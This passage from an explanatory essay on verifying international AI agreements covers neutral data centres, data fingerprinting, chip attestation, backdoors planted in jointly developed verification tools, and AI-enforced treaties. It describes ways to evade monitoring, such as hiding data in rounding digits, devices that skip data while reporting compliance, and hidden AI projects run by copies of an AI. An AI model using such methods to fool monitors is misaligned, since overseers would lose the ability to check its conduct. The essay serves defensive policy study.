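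2. While A's chips work, the agreed equipment computes fingerprints of the data and sends them to B.
3. A later sends the data itself, encrypted, to the neutral data centre, which confirms that it matches the fingerprints.
4. The neutral centre runs B's secret tests on A's secret data, gives both parties the result and deletes the data.

The fingerprints could come from devices in the network cables, from the chips' own attestation features, or from both, so that the two can be checked against each other. Attestation is available now, but a state that holds the chips could use the physical attacks described earlier against it. The network devices don't rely on the manufacturers' keys, but they need more research.

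The neutral data centre is a joint machine in almost every respect. Both parties would help to build, maintain and guard it, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. It would hold their secrets rather than their weapons, and each party might keep the right to erase or destroy its memory if the other tried to seize it. This right would be dangerous in M, since either party could use it to destroy both sides' resources. In the data centre, using it would destroy some computers, but A would still have its own copy of the data.

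Harack and colleagues also suggest that states could gradually move their own AI work into neutral data centres, each side matching the other's steps. A state that left the agreement would lose the chips it had placed there. This resembles a partial hand-over, because each state puts something valuable where it can't easily take it back.

They think that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort, but warn that one party might smuggle information out of a monitored building in the last digits of ordinary numbers, where it would look like rounding error. The parties could start building a neutral centre immediately, but much of the scheme depends on solving security problems, some of which have no publicly known solution. Scher and Thiergart call trusted computing facilities of this kind "a tall order".

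Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a smaller facility in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Small clusters of computers that both sides can physically secure would repeat parts of A's work to confirm that A had described it correctly. They expect that states will probably be able to evade the technical checks until research advances substantially. One unsolved task they list is automatically comparing a scan of a chip with its published design.

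Besides using machines, states could protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence services. Whistleblowers could reveal a secret data centre that no device in the declared one would detect. This kind of evidence is available sooner than evidence from machines, but its value depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. It would also be harder to get if an AI ran the hidden project with copies of itself.

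### Backdoors in the checking tools

Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could use joint development to plant a "verification backdoor" in the tools. If engineers from A and B wrote the software for the network devices together, one of A's engineers could add a flaw that makes the device skip certain data. A could then train a forbidden model while the device reported compliance. If the false reports persuaded B to limit its own AI, B would be worse off than with no device.

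Their remedy is to develop the tools in public and pay large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Harack and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier paper, propose the same thing. They think even the United States and China could miss something if they worked alone or only with each other, and suggest raising the rewards with each new version.

A state that finds a flaw may keep it secret, because a hidden way to cheat on an important treaty could be worth far more to it than any prize. The prize doesn't have to match that value, since it only has to attract capable people who have no use for the flaw, and A can't stop all of them from looking. The more serious limitation is that publishing the design doesn't show that a particular device follows it, so the parties would still need the checks on compilers, chips and finished devices from earlier sections.

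Harack and colleagues also raise the possibility of using two devices that neither side has to trust completely. A cable in A's data centre could run through a device that A designed and another that B designed. Each device would compute a fingerprint of the same data, so if A's device skipped something, the fingerprints wouldn't match. A third device from a neutral country could help show which of the others was wrong. Only A's device would keep a copy of the data, because A wouldn't want B's device to store it. A would therefore have to confirm that B's device could send out only fingerprints.

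This is a better defence than a single shared device when the task is simple enough for each side to design its own version. It works for fingerprints because every correct device gives the same answer. It would work less well for judgements such as whether a model is dangerous, because two devices could give different answers even if both were built honestly.

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification among the more suitable areas for rivals to work on together, despite the danger of backdoors. Tools that confirm what a state has declared are unlikely to make AI more powerful, and the parties can often limit what they reveal. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing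 weapons secrets.

### An AI that enforces the treaty

The machines described so far mostly detect violations or control chips, and leave the rest to governments. In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Nick Bostrom considered treaties that an AI would enforce. Two rival powers could create an enforcement agency run by a superintelligent machine that both had reason to trust. Both powers would continue to exist and run their own affairs, and the machine would act only when one of them broke the treaty.

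The machine might need almost as much power as a merger would require, though its task sounds more modest. In the disarmament game, a fine of more than 2 is enough to make both parties keep their promises. But to collect the fine, the machine must be able to overpower a state that has broken its promise and kept its weapons. If it can overpower either party, a backdoor in it would be nearly as dangerous as one in M.

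Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by advanced AI, and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its agreed aims for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift as people leave and their successors reinterpret the rules, but a computer system can store an exact description of its founders' aims in many places and repair any copy that differs from the rest.

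If they are right, Wei Dai's hope that the parties would have to check a joint machine only once looks more reasonable. However, the same method would preserve any mistake in the original description. The argument also depends on builders being able to give an AI the aims they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. A and B could limit both dangers by giving the machine an expiry date, although each would then have a reason to prepare for the day it shut down.

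Scher and Thiergart briefly discuss how states could get some of the benefit without a central enforcer by designing their own AIs to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help violate international agreements. If AIs did most of a country's intellectual work, its government might find it hard to cheat without their help. Scher and Thiergart thought designing such AIs was probably feasible for 2024 systems, given a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. B would also have to know that A had no unrestricted AI, which is the same problem as detecting hidden copies.

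### What exists in late 2026

States have built and tested instruments that report on plutonium. For AI, companies sell chips with attestation, and OpenMined and its partners have demonstrated a test that two organisations approved together. The more ambitious machines are still proposals or early research.

| Machine | Who built, funded or proposed it | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| British–Norwegian detector | The two governments | Tested on plutonium in 2012 and 2014 |
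| AVNG | VNIIEF, with US funding | Complete system demonstrated in 2009 |
| Detector with a 6502 processor | Kütt and Glaser | Laboratory prototype |
| FlexHEG | Petrie and colleagues, in a study for ARIA | Design, with major problems unsolved |
| Neutral data centre | Harack and colleagues | Proposal |
| Treaty-enforcing AI | Bostrom, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | Idea |

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most were the least mature. Ansari classed counting calculations on the chip, which includes the flexHEG design, as technically plausible but without a working prototype. A few companies now control the production of advanced chips, so states could require new features by dealing with those companies. Ansari expects this opportunity to shrink as production spreads, perhaps in about the time needed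 to develop the features and install them widely.

That is an argument for starting before there is a treaty. Scher and Thiergart want early work on flexHEGs and trusted data centres for a similar reason. Harack and colleagues note that engineers began developing ways to verify the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles years before the superpowers signed it. But Luke, drawing on experience with the AVNG, called research on advanced information barriers a waste of resources unless it is for a specific treaty, because engineers can't decide what to hide until they know what the treaty requires them to measure.

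Both views can be right about different parts of the work. A and B can't finish the rules for a machine until they have agreed on what it should do. But they will need trustworthy chips, compilers and inspection methods whatever they agree on, and those take the longest to develop.
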